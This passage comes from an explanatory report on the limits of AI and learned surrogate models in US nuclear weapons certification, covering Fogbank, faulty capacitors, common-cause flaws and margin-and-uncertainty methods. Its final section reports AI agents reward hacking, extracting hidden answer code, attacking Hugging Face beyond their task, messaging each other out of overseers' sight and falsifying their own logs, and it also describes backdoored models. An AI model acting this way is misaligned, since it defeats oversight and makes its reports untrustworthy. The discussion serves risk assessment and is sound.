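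A learned system might have helped here. Software can run far more crash sequences than a team of engineers, and one of those sequences might have shown a part moving without anyone touching it, but only if the underlying simulation allowed parts to move and break in ways the designers had not intended. A surrogate trained on simulations in which certain steps always needed a person would have learned that assumption and rated the bomb safe. An AI design tool set to minimize weight could also have caused this kind of flaw by removing a second barrier that had made no difference in any of its training cases.

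### Fogbank

In 2000 NNSA began a programme to extend the life of the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles. The programme needed a classified material code-named Fogbank, which the government had last made in the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that NNSA had kept few records of how the material was made and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. Most of the production facilities were gone too.

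NNSA knew that making Fogbank again was among the programme's highest risks, and it had a sensible plan to build a new facility early, practise meanwhile in a small pilot plant, and consider a substitute material. But the facility opened about a year late, and NNSA moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes and did less work there than planned. It initially dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. It also lacked simulations from Los Alamos good enough to show conclusively that the substitute would behave the same way, and the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests.

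In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, but this did not prevent a delay, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the overrun at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute and $24 million to keep the Pantex assembly plant on standby. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads while it waited. To catch up, NNSA planned to build more warheads a year than it had intended, which left less room for further error.

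The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal that explained the technical cause. Staff had rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from historical records, and their product was purer than the original. The warhead depended on the old impurity, so NNSA had to change the process to restore it.

People still disagree about the lesson. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argued that GAO's report showed terrible management, not a lack of expertise. GAO's dates partly support this, since the facility opened a year late and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. But even with better management, the staff would have started without knowing that the impurity mattered. They would only have had more time to find out. In a reply that the Center also published, NNSA said that retirements had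 complicated the work and that the new Fogbank was as good as the original, if not better.

AI could have searched the surviving records faster, but it could not have found a fact that nobody had written down. Its value depends heavily on how well earlier staff documented their work. By contrast, staff at the now-closed Rocky Flats plant recorded in detail every process for making plutonium parts, and those records still guide decisions (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

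With measurements of both old and new Fogbank, a machine-learning system might well have detected that the new batches were purer, but an engineer would still have had to suspect that the higher purity was a problem. An AI agent asked to improve the process would probably have made the same mistake as the staff, perhaps more thoroughly, because higher purity looks like success. The AI agents proposed under Genesis for plutonium purification would have the same difficulty, because they can rank methods only by criteria people have thought to give them.

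The same GAO report describes another refurbishment, of two versions of the B61 bomb, that is more relevant to AI. NNSA assumed that modelling would be enough to design a component properly and that a physical test would then succeed, and it left no time in the schedule for failed tests. Some tests failed, and both the Air Force and Livermore's reviewers recommended delaying production for more testing. NNSA went into full production anyway. It later agreed to additional tests, which it planned to finish after all the refurbished bombs were back in the stockpile.

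The models here were ordinary simulations, and managers chose the schedule. A faster surrogate model would not have led them to wait. If anything, predicting success earlier would have given them another reason not to schedule time for failures.

### A five-dollar capacitor

In spring 2019 NNSA told Congress that it had found a problem with capacitors, small components that store electric charge, in two weapons: the B61-12, a new version of the B61 bomb, and the W88 Alt 370, an upgrade to a submarine warhead. Charles Verdon, who then ran NNSA's weapons programmes, explained in *Status of the B61-12 Life Extension and W88 Alteration 370 Programs* (2019) that the parts had worked in every test of components, assemblies and complete systems, including flight tests. They had also met the requirements in early tests about three years before.

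Engineers stressed the capacitors beyond their intended use, with higher voltages, heat and mechanical shock, to find out whether they would last 20 to 30 years. Some did not meet the reliability requirement in these tests. An outside panel advised NNSA to replace them and accept a delay of 18 to 20 months.

The House Armed Services Committee's hearing transcript, *Status of the B61-12 Life Extension and W88 Alteration 370 Programs* (2020), puts the original capacitors at about $5 each and the replacements at about $75. It puts the cost of the delay at $600–700 million for the B61-12 and $120–150 million for the W88, or up to $850 million altogether. NNSA would have to buy more than ten million capacitors before the difference in price reached even the low estimate of $720 million. But according to Verdon, the stricter manufacturing standard did not exist at the start, so NNSA could not simply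 have bought the better part then.

Verdon said the main cause was variation between production lots of the same part from the same supplier, which NNSA had underestimated. The mistake mattered more than it would have during the Cold War, because NNSA now bought about 70% of its components from outside suppliers, up from 30%. He said the agency would test parts harder and earlier. In April 2022, NNSA told the Senate Armed Services Committee that both weapons had reached first production.

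The capacitors passed their early tests, so a learned system trained on those results would probably have predicted that later lots would pass too. Given detailed measurements from every lot, it might have identified unusual lots for engineers to stress first. That would have been a good use of AI, and it might have saved a year. But NNSA changed its mind because of additional physical tests on parts that had already passed, and the first Genesis plan for materials aimed to reduce that kind of testing. Software that chose parts by price and past results might well have picked the five-dollar capacitor, as people did.

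NNSA accepted a large cost and an embarrassing hearing to keep doubtful parts out of the stockpile. Verdon called replacing them the prudent approach. The delay shows that NNSA's testing worked. A capacitor that passed the stress tests but failed in its fifteenth year, after the plants had fitted the part to every bomb, would have been a harder problem.

### When every warhead shares the flaw

A common-cause defect is a single flaw shared by every unit of a design or production batch. Suppose instead that a warhead type has 1,000 units and each fails independently with a probability of 2%. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. A planner can therefore expect about 20 failures, give or take 4, and the chance of more than 50 is below one in a hundred million.

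Now suppose that there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 warheads share a disabling flaw and a 98% chance that none has it. The average is again 20 failures, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. Average reliability is 98% in both cases, but the shared flaw could remove an entire type of warhead from the arsenal.

Planners usually compensate for unreliable weapons by assigning more of them to a target. If each warhead has a 2 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the probability that two warheads both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. If the failures come from a shared flaw, both warheads fail together, so the probability stays at one in 50.

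Having different warhead types gives better protection, as long as they do not share the same part. The capacitor problem affected an aircraft bomb and a submarine warhead at the same time. Replacing the parts also threatened to delay new fuzes for land-based missiles, according to Defense Daily's *Drive to Replace Capacitors for Refurbished Nukes Causing Delays*. The B61-12 reduces variety by replacing four older versions of the bomb. An Air Force general told the House committee that a single version would be easier to manage and maintain than four. However, one flaw could now affect the bombs that replace all four versions.

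In one respect, a flaw shared by every warhead is easier to find than one confined to a single production batch, because inspectors can find it by opening any warhead, provided they know what to look for. If a flaw affects only a tenth of the warheads and technicians examine one at random each year, the chance that they miss it for ten years running is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

AI could make flaws shared across warhead types more likely, because the laboratories would reuse the same model. An engineer's misjudgement of a component usually affects one project, but the same error in a surrogate model could affect every warhead type designed with it. Ordinary simulation programs can already spread errors this way, but AI agents working on many parts at once would spread them faster.

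If two reviewers each miss a certain flaw 10% of the time, independently, both miss it 1% of the time. If both ask the same language model and accept its answer, they could both miss the flaw as often as the model does. The three weapons laboratories already share the OpenAI models on Venado. They would lose some of the benefit of checking each other's work unless at least one laboratory in each check did its calculations without those models.

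### False alarms and the pressure to test

Software that searches for defects will sometimes report one that does not exist. For example, a warhead type might have a 2% chance of a serious shared flaw, and the software might detect such a flaw 95% of the time but also raise an alarm on 5% of sound types. These figures are invented, but quite favorable to the software. In 1,000 such cases, 20 types would be flawed and the software would catch 19 of them. It would also raise an alarm on 49 of the 980 sound types, so nearly three in four alarms would be false.

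If a suspected flaw does not exist, engineers would normally spend some months investigating, find nothing and move on. The danger is greater if the investigation is inconclusive. A suspicion about how the nuclear part would behave is hard to disprove without a nuclear test, and the laboratory director must state each year whether a test is necessary.

There is no well-documented public case of a false alarm that led the United States to resume testing. The nearest evidence concerns the political use of real problems, such as the trouble manufacturing a warhead material called Fogbank. In 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that newspapers were using Fogbank to cast doubt on stockpile stewardship as a whole. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says others used it to argue for designing replacement warheads, when, in its view, Fogbank production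 had only needed some priority. Both groups oppose new warheads and have an interest in playing the problem down, but people did draw conclusions about the entire stockpile from a problem with one material.

A warning from an AI system could be harder to resolve if nobody could explain what triggered it. With the capacitors, engineers could point to parts that had failed in bench tests, and an outside panel could examine the same results. Before a director reports a defect found by AI, the laboratory would need comparable evidence, such as a measurement on a real component or a full simulation that shows the same fault.

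## Can a learned model be trusted when no full test can check it?

Engineers can find a surrogate model's own mistakes by running the slow simulation it imitates. Finding the simulation's mistakes requires measurements, and American measurements of complete nuclear explosions stopped in 1992.

### How engineers train a surrogate

Suppose a manufacturer makes a plastic clip that must carry a load of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram bag. Its simulation takes a day to predict the load at which the clip breaks. Engineers run the simulation at 40 temperatures between 20 and 60 °C, which gives them 40 pairs of temperature and breaking load. They use 30 of these pairs to train the surrogate. A program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the surrogate to shrink the average squared gap between the surrogate's predictions and the simulation's.

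The engineers then test the surrogate on the ten pairs they kept back. If its predictions are all within one newton of the simulation's results, they have good evidence that the surrogate, which runs in a fraction of a second, can replace the simulation between 20 and 60 °C. In the same way, Jared Kirsch, a doctoral student at Texas A&M University and an intern at Sandia, held back several points from a surrogate's training data to estimate its error and the uncertainty in that estimate.

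The test doesn't measure how well the surrogate predicts the strength of real clips. If a real clip at 60 °C breaks at 112 newtons, while the simulation gives 120 and the surrogate 121, the surrogate is wrong by nine newtons. Eight of those come from the simulation, so the engineers would see only a one-newton error when they checked the surrogate against the ten held-back runs.

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that uses the thickness of glacier ice and its friction with the ground to predict how fast the ice moves. The network's developers trained it on a simplified ice simulation, which modellers often use because the more accurate equations take longer to solve. Even a network that copied the simulation perfectly would repeat its errors. Jakeman, who works at Sandia, and his colleagues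 complain that good practice in scientific machine learning has lagged behind the use of the models.

### Outside the training range

In the simulation, the clip loses half a newton of strength for each degree, from 140 newtons at 20 °C to 120 at 60 °C. A surrogate that has learned this pattern will predict about 105 newtons at 90 °C, which meets the requirement. But the plastic softens above 75 °C, and a real clip at 90 °C breaks at 40 newtons. The surrogate's output looks the same as a correct prediction. Testing it on the ten held-back runs could not reveal the mistake, because they came from the same range as the training runs and showed no softening either.

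It is easy to see that 90 is more than 60, but real components have many more inputs, such as dimensions, materials, loads and ages. Each input to a design can be within its usual range even though no training run combined them in that way, so an engineer who checks the inputs one by one will find nothing wrong.

Weapons work often uses models beyond the range of their data. In *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, Acquesta (2024) writes that Sandia's needs differ from those of industry and universities partly because solutions "require extrapolation beyond the space of available data". In their 2023 strategy, Ahrens and colleagues hoped that learned models would automatically discover "non-intuitive" component designs. Designs that no engineer would have thought of are the least likely to resemble past designs. But George Miller's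 condition for doing without nuclear tests was that changes stay well grounded in the old test data.

*Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) reports how quickly a model's accuracy can drop when conditions change. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had a neural network classify spectrograms, pictures of how a signal's frequencies vary over time, and added increasing amounts of random noise. The network got 84% right at the lowest noise level and 12.5% at ten times that level. The accuracy of a version designed to withstand noise fell from 87.5% to about 22%.

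Every percentage in these results is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests a test set of only about 32 examples. On a test that small, the gap between the two versions means little, but a fall from 27 correct answers to 4 is too large to attribute to chance. The network was a classifier, not a surrogate, and noise is a different challenge from an unfamiliar design, but the result shows that an accuracy figure applies to the conditions of the test that produced it.

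Designers can also go wrong within the training range, because they pick the designs that the surrogate scores highest. Suppose the manufacturer has 10,000 clip designs that would all break at 100 newtons, and the surrogate's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 newtons. On average, the highest of 10,000 such errors is about 3.9 standard deviations above zero, so the best-looking design will score about 119 newtons. The engineers will believe they have found a margin of 19 newtons, but all of it is the surrogate's error. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because real designs differ in strength and similar designs tend to share errors, but it still makes the chosen design look stronger than it is.

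Running the full simulation on the surrogate's top-ranked design corrects for the surrogate having overrated it, but not for errors in the simulation itself. If the simulation overrates some designs, a search through thousands of candidates will tend to find them, and running the same simulation again will give the same inflated result.

Jakeman and colleagues write that a surrogate model used for design has to be accurate only along the path the search takes, whereas one used to assess risk has to be accurate across many conditions. A laboratory should not assume that a surrogate good at finding strong designs can also predict how often the chosen design will fail.

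### Margin and uncertainty

The weapons laboratories' standard method for judging whether an error matters is called "quantification of margins and uncertainties", or QMU. Los Alamos and Livermore began developing it in 2001. The margin, M, is how far expected performance exceeds what is required, and the uncertainty, U, is how wrong the estimate of that margin could be. If the ratio M/U is well above 1, the part should work even if the estimate is off.

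Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) reviewed QMU for NNSA in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, on behalf of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. They illustrate it with a petrol engine. If the spark has plenty of energy, the fuel ignites, and slightly more or less energy makes almost no difference. Near the minimum energy needed for ignition, a small change in temperature or fuel mixture can decide whether the cylinder fires. They call this region a cliff, and the margin is the distance from it.

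Surrogates are unreliable near cliffs, such as the point where the plastic clip softens. A surrogate trained only on the gentle slope before that point won't predict the softening. Training it on simulations run close to a cliff may not help much either, because, as Eardley and colleagues point out, the simulations themselves begin to break down there.

The JASON review called QMU highly promising but unfinished. It examined several weapons and found that M/U was between 2 and 10 for most of the known ways of failing. In at least one case the ratio was unsatisfactory and the laboratory changed the design. QMU was useful there because it directed money and effort to the weakest point, but it covers only failures that someone has already identified.

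### How one extra error changes the verdict

At 60 °C, the simulation predicts that the clip will carry 120 newtons. It must carry 100, so the margin M is 20 newtons. If the engineers believe the prediction could be wrong by 10 newtons, the uncertainty U is 10 newtons and M/U = 2, and most people would accept the clip.

Now the engineers replace the simulation with a cruder surrogate, which also gives 120 but could be wrong by another 15. If the two errors are independent, engineers usually combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root, so U = √(10² + 15²), or about 18, and M/U is about 1.1. If they more cautiously add the errors directly, U = 25 and M/U is 0.8. The same clip, with the same measurements, passes or fails depending on how the engineers combine the errors.

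The general formula is U² = 10² + 15² + 2r × 10 × 15, where r is the correlation between the errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that rise and fall together. Even a fairly weak correlation of r = 0.25 lowers the ratio to exactly 1, which means the uncertainty is as large as the margin.

The simulation's error and the surrogate's error could plausibly be linked. A simulation that sets the plastic's softening point a few degrees too high will overstate the clip's strength just above the true softening point. A surrogate that smooths out the sudden drop in strength may overstate it further. To estimate r, engineers need cases in which they know both errors, and they know the simulation's error only where they have a real measurement. For the performance of a whole warhead, those measurements come from the old nuclear tests.

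The engineers could avoid the argument by making the clip stronger. To bring M/U back to 2, they would need a breaking load of about 136 newtons if the errors are independent and 150 if they add. Extra margin protects against errors nobody has thought of, so plans to use AI to trim margins deserve more suspicion than plans to use it to find them. But Eardley and colleagues warn that a change made to increase a margin may itself add uncertainty.

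The weapons laboratories have disagreed about how to calculate and combine uncertainties. In February 2006 GAO reported that NNSA had adopted QMU as its principal method for assessing and certifying the stockpile, but that Livermore and Los Alamos applied it differently. Livermore officials gave GAO a single ratio for an important way one warhead could fail, but said the scientific support for their way of combining uncertainties was limited. Los Alamos officials preferred not to give a single ratio, partly because customers such as the Defense Department might think the method more formal than it was. NNSA replied that the approaches were complementary and that reaching the same answer by different methods adds confidence, which is a fair point if the methods really are different.

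Congress also asked for an outside study, which the National Academies published as *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology for Assessing and Certifying* (2009). Its main chapter, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, calls the method "sound and valuable" but says that an assessment needs more than a few M/U ratios. Among other problems, the laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two. If errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 2 means about one chance in 44 of falling short when U is one standard deviation, and about one in 32,000 when U is two. Definitions of the margin also differ. JASON subtracted U before calculating M, which would give the original clip a ratio of 1 instead of 2.

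According to the study, analysts must also separate variation between individual units from gaps in knowledge that affect all of them, because those gaps can hide a common-cause defect. A surrogate's error usually belongs in the second category.

Despite these disputes, JASON (2026), in a summary of its study of plutonium ageing, still treats margins and uncertainties as essential to annual certification. The certification process can therefore already account for a learned model's errors, if somebody can put a defensible number on them.

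### Remedies and their limits

Building physical laws into a surrogate does not rule out every wrong answer. For the clip, engineers might require that strength never falls below zero and never rises with temperature, but the wrong prediction of 105 newtons at 90 °C satisfies both rules. Some methods go further and train the network to satisfy the governing equations. The network can then predict accurately outside its training data if the equations hold there, but if they omit softening, its predictions will too.

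Another common approach is to train an ensemble, a group of surrogates that start from different random numbers or are trained on different parts of the data. If ten surrogates give widely different answers, the engineers know they need to look more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence, because ten surrogates trained on the clip runs could all continue the same straight line and agree on about 105 newtons. Averaging their answers would reduce the random differences but not the mistake they share.

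Conformal prediction comes closer to a guarantee. Engineers hold back, say, 99 simulation runs, rank the surrogate's errors on them from smallest to largest, and use the 95th error as the plus-or-minus margin on each new prediction. If the new case comes from the same mix of cases as the 99, the simulation's answer will fall within that margin at least 95% of the time, whatever kind of surrogate they use.

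The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same mix as the held-back runs. A design that a search picked for its high score does not, and neither does a clip at 90 °C. If the errors between 20 and 60 °C were a newton or less, the method would still report 105 plus or minus 1 newtons for that clip. The 95% is also an average over all cases, so the band could fail much more often for the few unusual designs that matter most. Engineers would need at least 999 held-back runs for 99.9% confidence, and at least 999,999 to limit failures to one in a million. Even then, the band covers the simulation's result, which may differ from how a real clip would behave.

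For the clip, these three methods would probably all support the same wrong answer, because all of them would rely on runs at or below 60 °C. When a report says that a surrogate obeys physical laws, agrees with related models and has a narrow error band, those findings rest mostly on the same evidence, so they are not three independent reasons to trust it.

New runs of the full simulation add evidence about the surrogate's accuracy. If the engineers run it at 90 °C, and it includes softening, they will find the error in a day. But it is hard to choose which conditions to simulate. Some programs choose the points where the surrogate's estimated uncertainty is highest. This is efficient, but it misses places where the surrogate is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low. It would be wise to add some random points and some where experienced designers distrust the surrogate.

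No one can check a learned model against the full simulation for every possible combination of inputs. With 20 inputs, testing just a high and a low value of each in every combination would take 2²⁰ runs, more than a million. At one run a day on one machine, that would take nearly 2,900 years. Good sampling needs far fewer runs, and a supercomputer can do many at once, but the results could still change sharply in a narrow region between the sampled points. The laboratories should at least run the full simulation on any design they intend to build, since that requires checking only one known set of inputs.

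The National Academies call comparison with experiment the only way to quantify model error, the difference between a simulation's equations and nature. Engineers could test the clip in an hour with an oven and a weight. They can also test many warhead components, such as the capacitors that failed NNSA's stress tests, and decide whether to trust a surrogate for such a component by comparing its predictions with the results.

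GAO noted that some parts of a whole warhead's operation cannot be tested outside a nuclear explosion. Hydrodynamic and subcritical experiments can rule out some models, but the laboratories then have to infer from those experiments how the weapon would behave. According to the National Academies, even after a simulation has matched a set of experiments, it is not clear how to estimate its accuracy for an experiment that nobody has done. Experts have to judge whether the new problem is close enough to the old ones. Jakeman and colleagues describe a similar problem in other sciences, where there are fewer supporting data as a model moves from simple checks to its intended use and the processes become more complex.

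A laboratory could withhold some of the old nuclear test results from the learned model and compare its predictions with them. This would be worth doing, but a good score could mislead. Scientists have already adjusted the simulations to fit past tests, so a surrogate trained on those simulations already contains some information about the withheld results. Anderson and colleagues warn about leaks of this kind, in which information from the evaluation gets into development and inflates the score. Developers can cause one just by repeatedly checking a model against the same small set of examples. With roughly a thousand tests, many of them of designs unlike today's warheads, the laboratories would soon run out of untouched examples.

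### Sandia's work on credibility

Researchers at Sandia have spent years studying how much evidence is needed to trust a learned model. They start from the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which the laboratory published in 2007 for ordinary simulations. It grades the evidence for a simulation from 0 to 3 in areas such as its physics, code, validation and treatment of uncertainty. The required grade rises with the consequences of the decision and with how much the decision depends on the simulation.

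In Acquesta's account of the uncertainty scale, level 0 suits early scoping studies and allows judgement alone. Level 1 is for supporting design and level 2 for supporting qualification. Level 3, for decisions such as certification, calls for independent peer review and no significant assumptions about the uncertainties. The clip's 1.1 would not meet level 3, because it assumes that the errors are independent.

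The scheme can consistently permit AI in one job and rule it out in another. A surrogate that helps a designer sort through early ideas needs little evidence, but the same surrogate would need much more before its output could go into a certification file. Labels matter because work that begins as scoping can end up as the basis for a final decision without anyone gathering the stronger evidence that decision requires.

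Adapting the scale to learned models has proved difficult. In an ordinary simulation, verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. A learned model does not start with equations, so it is unclear what to check. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any well-behaved function, but Acquesta points out that training may get stuck before it finds a good approximation. She also looks at hybrid models, in which a neural network corrects a simulation known to be incomplete. The correction can reduce the simulation's error, but the network's design, weights and numerical errors add uncertainties that must also be included in U.

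Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes a project on learned models that draw on expensive and limited test data from stockpile inspections. The researchers wanted to separate unavoidable variation from uncertainty that more data or a better model would reduce, so that the laboratory could focus on the latter. Safta, Sargsyan and Robbe (2025) wrote in *Uncertainty-aware Machine Learning Surrogates for Scientific Applications* that surrogates often have to learn from limited, noisy or biased data, whether from experiments or detailed simulations, and that uncertainty estimates are therefore necessary.

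Explanations of a model's output might also help experts judge it. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a draft scale for rating these explanations too. At the top level, developers would have to justify rigorously why they need a model that people cannot interpret directly, and reviewers from outside the institution would examine the explanations. Goode and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed standards for explanations and seldom test whether they are accurate.

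Anderson and colleagues give an example of why that testing matters. Experts expected a network that classified spectrograms to focus on vertical stripes, and maps of what had influenced its answers did sometimes show them. Closer inspection showed that the network had labelled those spectrograms "curtains", a category left over from its original training on everyday photographs. The error was easy to spot, despite the plausible explanation, only because the answer was a word. If a surrogate predicted the wrong load for an equally bad reason, its output would be a number, and the error would be harder to notice.

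Sandia's researchers have identified the right questions and been candid about how many remain unanswered. But most of this work is proposals and drafts. In May 2024, Acquesta described progress towards a certification process for trusted AI as a five-year goal. The Department of Energy proposed its AI-integrated certification environment less than two years later.

### The older simulations were tuned too

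Supporters of learned models have a strong reply, which is that weapon designers were fitting their simulations to test results long before anyone used machine learning. A National Academies study describes four adjustable settings, known as knobs, that stood in for physics the laboratories did not understand in detail. Users set them to values that seemed reasonable and best matched a chosen set of data, often from underground tests. The study called the four knobs together the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. Rejecting a surrogate simply because it was fitted to data would mean also rejecting the simulations that underpin the present stockpile.

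Fitting a neural network is riskier than setting the knobs in a simulation, however. Four knobs give a designer little freedom, so if a simulation matches many different tests, the physics in the rest of it is probably about right. A neural network may have millions of adjustable numbers and can match almost any set of results, so a good match is much weaker evidence. Sandia National Laboratories makes a similar distinction between ordinary simulations, which scientists derive from physics or other knowledge and use data only to adjust, and learned models, which depend mainly on the data. When a designer moves away from the old tests, the knob settings may no longer be right, but the equations around them still conserve energy. An experienced physicist can also judge whether a knob's setting makes sense.

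The people who used the older simulations also had a record of predictions. Eardley and colleagues estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 American nuclear tests, or 2%, had surprised the experts, either by failing to produce the expected yield or by producing one when nobody expected it. They based the figure on informal conversations and suggested that an independent historian make a proper count. It measures the judgement of designers who had computers to help them, not the accuracy of the computers. Still, those designers made predictions before each test and then learned whether they were right. A learned model of a whole warhead cannot build up such a record unless nuclear testing resumes. The same is true of much of today's simulation software, which NNSA developed after testing stopped, so this is partly an argument for caution about simulation in general.

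A surrogate is easier to defend than a knob in one respect, because a designer who doubts it can have the laboratory run the full simulation and measure the difference. No calculation can show whether a knob setting will hold for an untested design. A model trained directly on measurements lacks this advantage, as does a neural network that supplies missing physics inside a simulation, because neither has a slower version to check it against. For ordinary surrogates, the advantage suggests that designers should use them to search, but run the full simulation for any result that goes into a qualification or certification file. This takes computer time and sometimes adds weeks to the schedule, and managers will be tempted to skip it once the surrogate has been right many times in a row.

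## Could an AI agent cheat, deceive or be sabotaged in this work?

A designer who doubts a surrogate model's prediction can check it by running the full simulation. But if an AI agent sets up that simulation, runs it and writes the summary, the designer also needs to know that the agent ran the right case and reported every result.

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to find a lighter version of the plastic clip that still carries 100 newtons in simulation. The agent might make an ordinary mistake, such as entering a temperature in the wrong units, and report a pass that looks reasonable. It might rerun the simulation with slightly different settings until one run reaches 100 newtons, and submit only that run. This satisfies the test but defeats its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent might lower the required load in a file it had no permission to change. Or someone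 might have tampered with the model before the laboratory received it, so that it reports a pass whenever a certain part number appears.

In all these cases the engineer gets the same summary, which says the clip passed. A second calculation will usually expose a mistake, and locked files prevent unauthorised edits, but neither gives much protection against a model that behaves normally until a particular part number appears in its input.

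### Mistakes that look like findings

In the summer of 2026, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI working out what its agents had done during a hacking incident in July. Two of them worked for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the results. The investigators had records of about 1,300 agent runs, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the analysis to other agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data in making a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two datasets and reported them.

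METR thinks a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would not have made most of these errors. It also says nobody could have done the investigation in the time available without AI. A laboratory that asks an agent to read ten thousand simulation results would be in much the same position. Its engineers would rely on the agent's summary because they had no time to read the results themselves, so they would have trouble noticing what it left out.

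The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that code with an innocent description was malicious. METR had a second agent review the case, and it suggested the first might have overstated the problem. A laboratory should therefore be wary of using one agent to check another, especially if both run on the same model.

### Passing the test instead of doing the job

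METR (2026) encountered reward hacking when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. METR usually measures capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

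METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remain for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

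A weapons laboratory could make the same measurement error if it judged an agent by how many of its designs passed. Some might have passed because of shortcuts nobody had caught rather than good engineering.

Other models do this too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran 475 hacking tests on each of five models, and all five attempted to cheat, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope, a definition that does not assume the model intends to deceive. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so a laboratory can't count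 on the next model to cheat less.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous where success is hard to verify. AISI does not mention warheads, but the performance of a complete warhead is among the hardest things in engineering to verify.

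Later figures differ widely between models. The security company Gray Swan tested for reward hacking in 25 scenarios, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's Claude models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A laboratory could therefore greatly reduce the risk by choosing its model carefully. Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

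Even a low rate of cheating adds up over a long project. If an agent does 100 jobs and cheats on each with an independent probability of 0.8%, the chance that it cheats on at least one is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. The rate in ordinary engineering may well be lower than in scenarios designed to look for cheating. It could also be higher, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested. The blogger thezvi quotes this finding from OpenAI's safety documentation in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

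### Going beyond the task

The July incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents shared an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 of them used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found that their main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scoring worked, and that they went ahead even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Some agents also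 tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small, obvious falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts.

The third investigator, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. He writes that they mistakenly worried the scorer would fail them if they had clearly cheated. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

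A weapons laboratory would presumably avoid much of this setup. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, had turned off its filters against hacking for the evaluation, and ran about 95% of the agents involved on a research model it did not intend to release. But engineers can easily set an impossible task without knowing it, such as asking for a lighter, cheaper part that is just as strong when no such part exists. The useful answer is then that it can't be done, but an agent trained to complete tasks may keep looking for a way to get a passing result.

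Clear limits help keep an AI agent within its task. In an AISI simulation with no access to real systems, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. When researchers told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, the rate fell substantially. A laboratory could easily use the same instruction, but it should also block the forbidden actions.

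OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra raised about half as many of the more serious warnings. The two tests put the model in different situations, and neither shows how it would behave with a warhead simulation, so a laboratory would need tests based on its own work.

### Reports that leave things out

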